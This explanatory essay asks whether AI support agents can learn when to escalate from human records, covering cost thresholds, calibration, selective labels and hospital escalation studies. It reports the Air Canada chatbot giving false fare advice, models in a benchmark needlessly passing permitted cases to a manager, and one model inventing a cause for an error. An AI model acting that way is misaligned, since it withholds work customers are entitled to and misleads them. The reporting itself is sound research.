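# Can AI agents learn when to escalate from records of human escalation?

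## What an escalation decision is and when it is correct

Escalation means passing a case to a person with more skill, information or authority. In support desks, hospital triage and back offices, a first-line worker resolves the cases they can and passes the rest to a specialist. Increasingly, the first-line worker is an AI agent, a language model that can look up accounts and take actions such as issuing refunds, and it has to learn when to escalate. Many organisations have years of records showing which cases their staff escalated, and training the agent on them is an appealing shortcut. Whether this works depends first on what makes an escalation correct.

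One example of this choice is a question that Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, put to the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022. He asked about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and the chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the refund, exchanged emails with staff for months and then took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

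A first-line worker who gets the same question as that chatbot can answer it or pass it to an employee who knows the fare rules. Answering has almost no downside if the answer is right and a large one if it is wrong. Passing the question on takes up some of the employee's time, whether or not the first-line worker would have answered correctly.

### Four reasons for passing a case on

A worker might escalate Moffatt's question for any of four reasons. The worker may lack the skill to answer it, because they don't know whether the airline accepts late claims. The worker may know the rule and want to make an exception, but lack the authority. The customer may ask for a person, or be so distressed that a person should take over. Or a written rule may require every bereavement claim to go to a specialist, however much the first-line worker knows.

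EGI's *Escalation*, a glossary entry taken from the FitSM-0 standard for IT services, separates functional escalation, to someone with different competencies or privileges, from hierarchical escalation, to someone with more authority. Atlassian's *What is an escalation policy?* adds automatic escalation, which a rule triggers when nobody acknowledges an alert in time. Neither source has a category for escalating because the customer wants it.

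Written policies for AI agents do address that wish, but they disagree about it. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated support conversations for testing agents, includes a telecom policy under which the agent transfers a customer "if and only if" the request lies outside what the agent can do. At the fictional bank in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the agent must first try to help a customer who wants a human, but may transfer the customer after four requests. Transferring a customer who keeps asking for a person about an ordinary billing question would therefore be an error under the telecom policy but correct at the bank after the fourth request.

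The reasons can also conflict within a single conversation. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 language models through support cases that kept the facts fixed and varied the simulated customer's manner. In one case, a service had been removed from a customer's plan by mistake. The written policy told the agent to confirm the mistake, restore the service and close the case, and made a manager available only after a refusal. All 20 models restored the service. When the customer then asked what had caused the mistake, 17 models replied that they could not see a cause and passed the case to a manager. The other three answered from the look-up result and closed the case. Across 41 similar items, models made this kind of hand-off in 31.2% of conversations with customers who wanted the reason behind an outcome, and in 3.8% of those with neutral customers.

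Deng and colleagues count these hand-offs as failures, which they are under the policy. One defence is that the look-up gave no cause for the error, so a model that answered might invent details. One of the three models that did answer told the customer that the error had happened during an update, which it had made up. Deng and colleagues reject this defence because the other two answered without inventing anything. Someone who judged the hand-offs by the harm they caused and prevented for the company and the customer, rather than by the policy, might still disagree.

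The information a worker needs also depends on the reason for escalating. A worker who may lack the skill needs an estimate of their own chance of being right. That estimate doesn't matter when the worker lacks the authority. For example, a clerk with a refund limit of 100 cannot issue a refund of 500, even if they are certain the customer deserves it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, therefore has its agent escalate if any one of several conditions is met: the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the next action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit.

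### What the records hold and what they leave out

A usable escalation record would show which of the four reasons led to the escalation, but most records do not. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Incident management process enriched event log* (2019), one of the few such logs open to the public, covers 24,918 incidents at an IT company in 141,712 rows. Its 36 columns include the times of opening, resolution and closing, the category, the urgency, the support group and the analyst in charge. One column counts how often the caller rejected the resolution. Another counts how often the incident changed hands, but does not distinguish transfers to a senior engineer from transfers to a colleague at the same level. No column gives the reason for a transfer or the analyst's confidence. The public version also lacks the text of the incidents, which a company working with its own log would normally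 have.

Commercial case systems can record even less. In Salesforce, escalation is a true-or-false field that either a person or a program can set. Google Cloud's support interface has a field for the reason, with values for slow resolution, missing technical expertise, serious business impact and "unspecified", but none for lack of authority or for a written rule. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for teams of people and agents, an agent that declines to act gives a category such as insufficient evidence, policy conflict or authority boundary, and the system stores it. That would help with future logs, but not with the years of logs that organisations already hold.

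A typical record consists of the case text, a transfer flag, some timestamps and the worker's name. Better forms could add the worker's reason and confidence, but no form can record what would have happened if the worker had decided differently. The log contains the specialist's answer if the worker escalated, or the worker's own answer and perhaps a complaint if not, but never what the other would have done. If Moffatt had paid full fare and not complained, Air Canada's files would presumably have shown the chat as closed, like any other.

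The obvious way to use such a log is imitation, or training a model to predict and repeat what people did in the same situation. Each training example pairs a case, as the worker saw it, with the worker's choice. Suppose the model learns that staff escalate 60% of tickets that mention a lawyer. Staff may do this because such tickets are hard, because of a standing instruction, or because they are nervous, and the training examples contain nothing to distinguish these reasons. Deciding whether to escalate requires a different number, the chance that the first-line worker would get the ticket wrong.

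### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the first-line worker, going on alone, gets the case right. Let c_w be the error cost, the cost of acting wrongly without escalating, and c_l the review cost, the cost of a specialist's time. Assume for now that specialists never err. Going on alone costs nothing with probability p and c_w with probability 1 − p, so on average it costs (1 − p) × c_w. Escalating costs c_l whatever happens. The worker should escalate when the second figure is smaller:

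c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is 0.9 when the error cost is 200 and the review cost is 20. A worker who is right 80% of the time on a type of ticket loses 40 on average by proceeding alone, so the worker should escalate, which costs 20. At 95%, the expected loss from proceeding is 10, so the worker should proceed.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, state the rule in this form for language-model agents and prove that no other threshold has as low an expected cost. Chow had already derived the idea in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that can either identify a pattern or reject it. The best such system rejects a pattern when the probability of its most likely identification is below a threshold, and no other rule rejects fewer patterns at the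 same error rate.

The rule is useful only if a review costs more than a correct answer and less than an error, as the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains. When there are only two possible answers, a review must also cost less than half as much as an error, because a random guess is wrong only half the time. For example, if an error costs 200 and a correct answer costs nothing, guessing on a yes-or-no question costs 100 on average, which is less than paying a specialist 120 to settle it.

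In the bereavement fare case, if a check by an employee had cost C$20 and the error had cost the C$812 that the tribunal awarded, the rule would have required a first-line worker to be about 97.5% sure before answering alone. That threshold is somewhat too high, because the rule needs the average cost of such errors, and few customers who get a wrong answer ever reach a tribunal. This average is hard to estimate, but review costs are easier. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies the same threshold rule to content moderation, calculates them by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly rate.

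Under this rule, an escalation is needed when it has a lower expected cost than going on alone. A missed escalation is a needed one that the worker did not make, and an unneeded escalation is one the worker made when going on alone had the lower expected cost. Judging whether a worker decided correctly therefore requires knowing both whether the worker escalated and whether escalation was needed. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into automatic checks, tests these separately. One check establishes whether the agent's reply connects the customer with a human, and the other establishes whether the conversation warranted it. The agent passes when the two results match.

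The word "expected" matters in these definitions because a correct decision can look wrong in hindsight. Suppose a worker has an 85% chance of being right on each of 100 tickets. Handling them all alone would produce about 15 errors and cost about 3,000, while escalating them all would cost 2,000. The worker should therefore escalate all 100, even though the specialist will only confirm the worker's answer on about 85 of them. A manager who reads the log afterwards may see those 85 reviews as wasted, but under the cost rule they were all correct escalations.

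### Calibration

The rule works only as well as the estimate of p. A calibrated worker's stated confidence matches how often the worker is right, so about nine in ten of the tickets on which the worker claims 90% confidence turn out well. An agent that takes many steps has to predict how the task will end. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Judging each step separately would not be enough, because many different next steps may be acceptable whether the task ends well or badly.

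DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that if an agent overrates its chances of success by a constant amount, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold by that amount. The expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction. An agent that adds 0.15 to every estimate and applies a threshold of 0.9 escalates only when its true chance is below 0.75, so it misses the escalations between 0.75 and 0.9. An underconfident agent escalates cases it should handle itself and fills the specialists' queue. The bias of real models is not constant. In their own tests, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the same model can overrate itself on one task and underrate itself on another.

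Overconfidence is the more common fault in current models, though its size varies a lot. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on question answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave its answers a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was not. On a support desk where the threshold is 0.9, a model with 98% confidence would never escalate. If it were right 82% of the time there too, every hundred tickets would contain 18 errors and cost 3,600, while sending all hundred to a specialist would cost 2,000.

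Models' confidence is less reliable before they start work. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chance of completing a computer task from the description alone. Every model was too optimistic, by 13 percentage points for the best calibrated (GLM-5.2) and 38 for the worst (Qwen3.5-9B), and the gaps widened on a harder set of tasks. The most extreme figures come from mathematics. Khaitan (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model choose open problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that passed an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled 10.3%. Letting the model pick its own problems probably inflates the gap, since its picks will include those where it most overestimates its chances.

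The same model did tend to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve. So an agent may rank its cases sensibly even if its stated probabilities are unreliable, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports this pattern for three ways of asking agents how sure they are. It recommends recalibrating the numbers before applying a threshold, by comparing stated confidence with outcomes on past cases. The correction need not be perfect everywhere because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. With a threshold of 0.9, mistaking a p of 0.88 for 0.92 changes the decision, but mistaking 0.93 for 0.99 does not.

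### When the specialist can be wrong too

Specialists also make mistakes, and reaching a person does not guarantee that the person corrects an earlier one. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada representative by telephone on the day of the chat and learned the approximate fare, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal had no evidence that the representative said anything, right or wrong, about claiming the fare afterwards.

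Let q be the probability that the specialist gets the case right. Escalating now costs c_l for the review plus, on average, (1 − q) × c_w for the specialist's errors. Going on alone still costs (1 − p) × c_w. Setting the first below the second and cancelling what they share leaves:

q − p > c_l/c_w.

The worker should escalate when the specialist's advantage exceeds the ratio of review cost to error cost, which is 0.1 in the running numbers. If q is 1, this is the earlier rule. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove the result in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* for a small model that can call on a larger one. They present it as a generalisation of a rule by Mozannar and Sontag, who had assumed that calling the expert was free. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give a more general version that compares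 expected losses, so that a wrong refund and a wrong legal notice can carry different losses. They also distinguish learning to defer from learning to reject, the field that grew out of Chow's work. Learning to reject leaves open what happens to a case after the rejection, while learning to defer trains a model to choose between answering and passing the case to a human, given how well each does.

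So a worker should sometimes keep a hard ticket and escalate an easier one. Suppose the worker has a 50% chance of getting a ticket right and the specialist 55%, perhaps because the customer's account is too muddled for anyone to sort out. The gain of 0.05 is too small to justify the review. On another ticket the worker is right 80% of the time and the specialist 98%, and the worker should escalate it despite being much surer of the answer. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold on p alone still works if the specialist is equally reliable on every case. If q is always 0.95, for example, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.85. A threshold on p alone can fail when specialists are strong on some kinds of case and weak on others, or when some cases have no answer that anyone could reliably find.

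Their analysis also covers the case where specialists can take only a certshare of the cases. The best policy is then the one that would be best at some particular review cost. In effect, a short-staffed specialist team raises c_l, so some escalations that are worth making in a quiet month are not worth making in a busy one. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to experts whose reliability changes over time, so that the comparison uses the value of q at the moment of the decision. A five-year log mixes decisions about specialists who have since left, improved or moved to other products. It also reflects the p of the human staff, and an AI agent that errs on different tickets needs help with different tickets.

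### Ten thousand tickets

For example, suppose a support desk receives 10,000 tickets. Without escalation, the first-line staff would get 1,000 of them wrong. An error costs 200, a review costs 20, and the specialists are always right. For simplicity, assume the staff would certainly get each ticket right or certainly get it wrong, so exactly those 1,000 need escalation. The staff escalated 600 of them, and 900 of the other 9,000.

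| | Worker would be wrong (1,000) | Worker would be right (9,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff escalated | 600 needed escalations, cost 12,000 | 900 unneeded escalations, cost 18,000 |
| Staff went on alone | 400 missed escalations, cost 80,000 | 8,100 correct answers, cost 0 |

The staff's decisions cost 110,000. Escalating only the 1,000 cases that needed it would cost 20,000, while escalating everything or nothing would cost 200,000. Those last two costs are equal because the worker is right on 90% of tickets overall, which is exactly the threshold. The desk can therefore reduce the cost below 200,000 only by distinguishing tickets that need escalation from those that don't. The staff saved 90,000 of the possible 180,000, or half.

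Most of the avoidable loss comes from the missed escalations. Each of the 400 cost 200 where a review would have cost 20, adding 72,000 in total, while the 900 unneeded reviews added 18,000. The share of correct decisions doesn't reflect this difference. A worker who never escalated would have been right on 9,000 tickets, compared with 8,700 for the staff, but at nearly twice the total cost.

How good the staff's decisions look also depends on the prices. If the error cost fell from 200 to 50 and every decision in the log stayed the same, the staff's choices would cost 50,000. Never escalating would cost the same amount, so the 1,500 escalations would have gained the company nothing.

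The log doesn't contain the table either. It has 1,500 tickets with the transfer flag set and 8,500 without, but it doesn't show how the 1,500 split into 600 and 900, or which 400 of the 8,500 should have been escalated. It records what people did, and we still need to find out how closely that matches what was needed.

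## Estimating how many needed escalations are missing from the records

In the 10,000-ticket example, 400 of the 8,500 tickets that the staff kept needed a specialist, but the log doesn't show which. A model trained on the log would treat all 8,500 as cases that needed no specialist.

"Not escalated" is therefore a less reliable label than "escalated". A specialist looks at each escalated ticket and can say whether it needed a specialist, but nobody looks again at the other tickets unless the customer or the company notices that something went wrong.

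### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this kind of problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Selective labels are outcomes known only for cases where someone made a particular decision. In their main example, bail, the court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant before trial. The released defendants are not a random sample, because judges pick the ones they expect to return. A judge may rely on things that are not in the file, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) stresses, so two defendants with identical files can carry different risks.

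D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem at a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the company could use the repayment record to check which of them was right. It couldn't check the cases where the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, because those had no repayment record.

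A more lenient AI agent on a support desk would keep some of the tickets that the staff escalated, say 500 of the 1,500. The log doesn't show how it would have answered them, so the agent could have made between 0 and 500 errors, costing between 0 and 100,000. More tickets of the same kind would not narrow that range.

Support logs are also less complete than bail records. A court always knows when a released defendant fails to appear, but a company often doesn't know when a first-line worker gave a wrong answer. The closest parallel is in medicine, where doctors give the definitive test for a disease mainly to patients they already suspect of having it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of the resulting error, known as verification bias, to Begg and Greenes in 1983. On the support desk, a manager who checked the staff's decisions only on tickets that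 a specialist had seen would find 600 needed escalations and no missed ones. The manager would conclude that the staff caught 100% of the tickets that needed escalation, when they caught 60%.

An ordinary accuracy test would not expose the error, because it measures how often the model agrees with tickets held back from the same log, and those tickets carry the same faulty labels. A model that copied the staff perfectly would score 100% and cost the desk 110,000. A model that escalated exactly the 1,000 tickets that needed it would cost 20,000 but score only 87%, because it would disagree with the log on the 400 needed escalations the staff missed and the 900 unneeded ones they made.

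Statisticians can correct for unrepresentative samples, usually by giving more weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. These methods assume that nothing outside the records influenced the decision, and that every kind of case had some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because experts all make the same decision on cases they find easy. If staff never escalate password resets, no specialist judges them, and weighting can't reveal that a few came from someone stealing an account.

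Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a different approach, called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers. It starts with the most lenient judge, who released the most defendants and so provides the most outcomes to compare a model with. On a support desk, the equivalent is the worker who escalates least. That worker's tickets would help only if the company knew which answers were right, so it needs a way to judge them that doesn't depend on what the staff decided.

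### Missed calls on hospital wards

Many hospitals have such a standard for calling their rapid response team, a group of critical care doctors and nurses who come to an ordinary ward when a patient suddenly gets worse. Ward staff are given written criteria for when to call. At the University Hospital in Bern, for example, the criteria include an oxygen saturation below 90%, a heart rate below 40 or above 140, and a systolic blood pressure of 90 or less. Researchers can go through the charts, find every recorded reading that met a criterion, and check whether anyone called.

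The afferent limb of a rapid response system is the part that notices a problem and summons the team. In afferent limb failure, a patient's chart shows a calling criterion, but staff call late or not at all. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies of how ward staff monitor patients and call for help. Nine reported delayed or missed calls, in 21.4% to 57% of patients who met the criteria. Part of the variation in these rates comes from differing definitions of a late call, with cutoffs ranging from 15 minutes to 24 hours.

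The lowest rate of late calls comes from a Brazilian hospital. *Delayed medical emergency team calls and associated outcomes* (Boniatti and colleagues, 2013) reports that staff called late for 246 of the 1,148 patients the team saw (21%). Of those 246, 61.8% died within 30 days, compared with 41.9% of the others. The highest rate comes from an American hospital, where staff took more than an hour to call for 977 of 1,725 patients (57%). Difonzo reports that hospital mortality there was 15% after a late call and 8% otherwise. In *Delayed emergency team calls and associated hospital mortality*, which used data from a trial in 23 hospitals, 30.2% of calls came more than 15 minutes after the chart first showed a criterion for calling. These patients' odds of death were 1.79 times as high, after adjustment for other differences.

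Most of these studies start from patients whom the team eventually saw, so they miss any patient who met the criteria, got no call and recovered. One study in Difonzo's review avoids this problem because its researchers checked 570 observation charts at four Australian hospitals, whether or not anyone had called. They found 23 unstable patients, and staff had failed to call the team for 10 of them (43%). With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds.

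Newer studies show no clear improvement. *Medical emergency team call within 24 h of medical admission* (2024) found afferent limb failure in 29% of 217 patients at an Australian hospital who needed the team within a day of admission. *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation* (Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues, 2025) found that 49.9% of 3,214 patients in Bern had met a criterion in the 24 hours before the reading that led to the call, though its data end in 2019. *Afferent limb failure revisited* (Tirkkonen, Skrifvars and colleagues, 2020) found a lower rate, 17% of 5,568 patients, but looked back only four hours.

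### How far the ward figures can be trusted

Patients whose readings had been abnormal for hours may have been sicker than those whose first abnormal reading led to a call, so late calls may not account for the whole gap in mortality. Bachmann and colleagues found that the odds of death were 3% higher for each hour of delay, but for the full group they could adjust only for age, type of admission and whether the patient had cancer. They adjusted for severity of illness only among patients who went on to intensive care.

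Some evidence counts against this explanation. Physician's Weekly, a magazine for doctors, quotes a researcher named Reardon, whose team found that patients died more often after late calls, even though they were younger and healthier to begin with. But they were also more likely to have trouble breathing or low blood pressure when help arrived, so their sudden illness may still have been worse.

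Other results are weaker than the headline figures suggest. *Documenting Rapid Response System afferent limb failure and associated patient outcomes* (Trinkle and Flabouris, 2011) found almost the same hospital mortality with afferent limb failure (39.3%) as without it (37.2%). Difonzo cites this study as evidence of higher mortality, but the figures given, 52.5% and 31.9%, compare patients whose criteria went unanswered in several periods with patients whose criteria went unanswered in only one. Tirkkonen and colleagues, who excluded patients with treatment limits, found higher mortality only when staff had failed to act on breathing problems. Late calls probably harm some patients, but these studies don't show how much of the gap in mortality is due to late calls.

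Severity can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) found that 24.4% of lung patients whom staff at a Nottingham hospital escalated at least once died in hospital, compared with 7.3% of the rest. Staff were escalating the patients most likely to die, so a model that treated death as the sign of a bad decision would learn from these records that escalation is dangerous.

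The criteria are an imperfect standard. The Nottingham hospital used a score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs, with a threshold of 5 for calling a doctor. Outside office hours, nurses took 8,971 sets of readings at or above the threshold, and only 6.5% led to an urgent review. Staff did not necessarily miss the other 93.5%, because the same patient can exceed the threshold many times in a night and may already have a treatment plan. The score also missed some cases, since 14.7% of the urgent reviews were for patients below the threshold.

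Staff seem to notice things that such scores leave out. *A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients* (Ede, Pickworth and colleagues, 2025) examined 390 English patients who had scored 7 or more. Staff followed the escalation policy for 72% of those who later went to intensive care and died, but for 43.2% of those who recovered without intensive care. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* (Sebat, Sebat and colleagues, 2026) tested eight simple observations, such as cold skin and laboured breathing, on 4,581 patients whom a team had come to see. When one patient in a pair died within a day and the other didn't, the observations ranked the one who died as at higher risk about 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a vital-sign score.

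So the ward figures measure how often staff departed from a written rule. Because some of those departures were sound, the figures don't give a miss rate that a support desk could use. But they show that a large gap between rule and practice can persist even where staff have written criteria, a team on call and patients whose lives are at risk.

### Auditing the unescalated cases

A support desk can start its audit with its written criteria, as the ward researchers did. If clerks may refund no more than 100, a search of the log will find every larger refund that a clerk made without approval. Other searches can find threats of legal action or bereavement claims that never reached a specialist. These searches take little enough work to run on all 8,500 tickets, but they find only possible missed escalations, since some criteria catch cases that didn't need escalation.

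The estimate also depends on what staff wrote down. Difonzo cites a study in which 77% of patients who had a serious event had at least one vital sign missing from their charts. In another study, researchers found afferent limb failure in 81% of patients on automatic monitors and 53% of those whom staff monitored by hand. More frequent readings give more chances to record that a patient met a criterion for escalation and nobody acted, so a desk with thorough notes may look worse than one with poor notes.

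The next check is to follow each ticket for some weeks and look for complaints, reopened cases, reversed payments or repeat contact about the same problem. This finds errors that no rule covers, but not those where the customer never learns that the answer was wrong. Suppose 30% of the customers behind the 400 misses come back, and so do 5% of the other 8,100 for unrelated reasons. The check would flag 525 tickets, of which 120 were misses, and leave 280 misses undiscovered.

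Estimating how many needed escalations both checks miss requires a random sample of all unescalated tickets. Reviewers should see each ticket as the first-line worker saw it, without the later complaint or refund, because knowing how a case ended makes its warning signs look obvious. They should also ask whether the benefits of escalating outweighed the drawbacks at the time, since a worker can reasonably decide not to escalate and still give a wrong answer. Ede and colleagues had two trained reviewers grade care from patients' records, and their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

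The sample size determines how precise the estimate is. Let m be the share of unescalated tickets that were misses, here 400 out of 8,500, or 4.7%. For a random sample of n tickets, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

With n = 400, the margin is 2.1 percentage points. A typical sample would contain 19 misses, and the desk could conclude that the rate was probably between 2.6% and 6.8%. The table shows what larger samples would add. It uses the review cost of 20 and assumes the desk knows that 600 of the staff's escalations were needed.

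| Tickets reviewed | Misses expected in the sample | Likely miss rate | Missed tickets among the 8,500 | Share of all needed escalations missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 19 | 2.6% to 6.8% | 220 to 580 | 27% to 49% | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 3.4% to 6.0% | 290 to 510 | 32% to 46% | 20,000 |
| 1,700 | 80 | 3.7% to 5.7% | 310 to 490 | 34% to 45% | 34,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviews, and a margin of one percentage point takes about 1,700. If the desk only wants to describe this log, about 1,430 reviews are enough, because the sample would cover a sixth of all the tickets in question. Even the smallest sample is enough to show that the staff missed at least a quarter of the needed escalations. That may be all a company needs to know before deciding whether to train an agent on its log. Having a second reviewer check every ticket would double the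 cost.

If a sample of n tickets contains no misses, the log may still contain some. The upper limit on the miss rate is then about 3/n, so with a sample of 400, the rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 64 tickets in the log.

The desk can get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by using the two quicker checks to divide the tickets into groups. Suppose the checks flag 1,000 tickets, which contain 250 of the misses, and the other 7,500 tickets contain 150. Reviewing 117 flagged and 283 unflagged tickets, then weighting each group's result by the group's size, reduces the margin of error from 2.1 points to 1.7. Reviewing only flagged tickets would find more misses per hour of work, but it would leave out the 150 in the unflagged group.

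Because misses are rare, even a low rate of reviewer error can distort the estimate. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of real misses but also wrongly mark 3% of the well-handled tickets as misses. In the sample of 400 they would report about 28 misses instead of 19, a rate of 7.1%. A larger sample would not correct this, and comparing two reviewers' verdicts would not reveal a misconception they share. The desk can estimate both error rates by mixing in tickets for which it already knows the right verdict. It can then subtract the 3% from the reported 7.1% and divide by the difference between 90% and 3%, which brings the estimate back to 4.7%.

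## Overconfidence and misjudged risk in human escalation

An audit can show that a desk's staff missed 400 needed escalations, but not why they missed them. Some may have known they needed help but hesitated to ask, while others may never have thought they needed it. How easily a company can correct these mistakes in the log depends on why the staff made them.

### Overrating oneself and misreading the case

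A nurse may recognise that a patient is seriously ill but overestimate the ward's ability to treat them, or may mistake a serious illness for a mild one. A support clerk may recognise a tax dispute but wrongly believe that they know the rules, or may mistake the dispute for an ordinary billing question.

Either way, the worker overestimates their chance of being right. A clerk who is equally overconfident on every ticket still ranks the tickets correctly from easiest to hardest, so a manager could correct the bias by telling the clerk to escalate more. But if a clerk mistakes tax disputes for billing questions and ranks them among the easiest tickets, the same instruction would send specialists many harmless tickets before a tax dispute.

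### Ward staff who felt in control

Shearer, Marshall and colleagues (2012) checked 570 charts at four Australian hospitals. Their paper, *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?*, looked at patients who had a cardiac arrest, went to intensive care unexpectedly or died. In 31 cases staff had called the rapid response team late or not at all, and the researchers interviewed 91 of the doctors and nurses involved to find out why.

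Of the 91, 69% had recognised that the patient met the calling criteria, and 76% had been "quite" or "very" concerned. But 45 of the 83 who gave complete answers (54.2%) had felt that the situation was under control on the ward. Difonzo gives this figure as 51.8%, which is the share who were waiting for a doctor's review or response. Another 14 said that their team had experience with this type of patient. Only one had felt too junior to call.

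These answers look like overconfidence in the ward's skill, but the interviews can't establish that. Most of the cases had ended badly, so the researchers heard little from staff who had felt in control and been right. In their chart survey, 22 of the 23 unstable patients came to no harm, whether or not anyone had called, which suggests that such staff are common. Shearer and colleagues attributed the missed calls mainly to ward culture and professional hierarchy.

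### Confidence that barely falls on hard cases

Testing for overconfidence requires cases with known answers. In 2013, Meyer, Singh and colleagues gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received each case in stages, and at each stage offered a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive test results, they listed any further help they wanted, such as tests, second opinions or referrals.

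The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If a rating of 7.2 means 72%, they overrated themselves by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. Subtracting 17 points from every rating would therefore correct the average for the easier cases but leave the doctors far too confident on the harder ones.

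The more confident doctors asked for fewer tests. On the harder cases, doctors wanted more reference materials but generally not more tests or consultations. Singh says in CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, a podcast on patient safety, that "when physicians most needed help, they actually didn't seek it out". Meyer suggests one reason is that doctors often never hear what happened to a patient after a difficult diagnosis. Support staff, too, often never hear what happened with the tickets they didn't escalate.

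Other studies find a similar pattern. Doctors in *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* (2023) had a median confidence of 8 out of 10 both on cases they solved and on cases they got wrong. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports that medical residents wanted extra resources in 59% of the cases they diagnosed correctly and 68% of the cases they misdiagnosed, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

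The pattern is not universal. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), clinicians who felt confident in their judgments of facial skin lesion images were right 4 to 7 percentage points more often than the average for all clinicians. In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which compared confidence with accuracy. They found little evidence of good calibration, but the errors included both overconfidence and underconfidence, and experience did not reliably reduce them. One of the reviewed studies linked higher confidence to more referrals, so confidence does not always discourage escalation. A company therefore can't assume that its own staff are overconfident, or that they all err in the same direction.

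### Injured patients whom doctors did not transfer

Emergency doctors at smaller American hospitals are supposed to transfer severely injured patients to a trauma centre. Failing to do so, called under-triage, corresponds to a missed escalation. Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues (2016), in *Testing a videogame intervention to recalibrate physician heuristics in trauma triage*, report that 30% to 40% of severely injured patients receive treatment outside trauma centres, largely because of doctors' decisions. One cause they identify is that doctors judge patients by their resemblance to a typical severe case.

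To change these judgements, Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues built a video game, *Night Shift*, in which characters react to the player's triage decisions. In *An Educational Video Game in Trauma Triage at Nontrauma Centers* (2025), they randomly assigned 800 doctors to play it for two hours or to receive no extra training. Of these doctors, 94% had already taken the standard trauma course, so they did not obviously lack knowledge of the guidelines. Both groups then worked through up to 36 simulated cases. Doctors who had played the game failed to transfer 22% of the severely injured patients, compared with 38% in the other group. But 39% of the patients they transferred had only minor injuries, compared with 34% in the other group.

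Mohan and colleagues also measured why the decisions changed. Their method assumes that each doctor forms an impression of how badly hurt a patient is and transfers the patient if that impression is above a cut-off. Severe cases make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The gap between the groups' averages, in standard deviations, measures how well the doctor tells them apart. This gap was 0.87 without the game and 1.00 with it. The cut-off changed more, falling from 0.53 to 0.14.

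These figures allow a rough calculation of each change's effect. If the cut-off lies t standard deviations above the average impression of a minor case, and the gap is d, the share of severe patients a doctor fails to transfer is

Φ(t − d),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. This formula gives 37% without the game and 19% with it, close to the observed rates. Lowering the cut-off alone would have reduced the share to about 23%, while improving recognition alone would have reduced it only to 32%. So the game mostly made doctors readier to transfer, and it improved their ability to recognise who needed it only a little.

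Only 58% of the control group took part in the simulation, compared with 87% of the group given the game, although the researchers' checks for bias from missing data didn't change their conclusions. The results also come from simulated patients. According to *Using a theory-based, customized video game as an educational tool*, the trial's main outcome is how the doctors triage real older patients over the following year.

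### Errors in both directions

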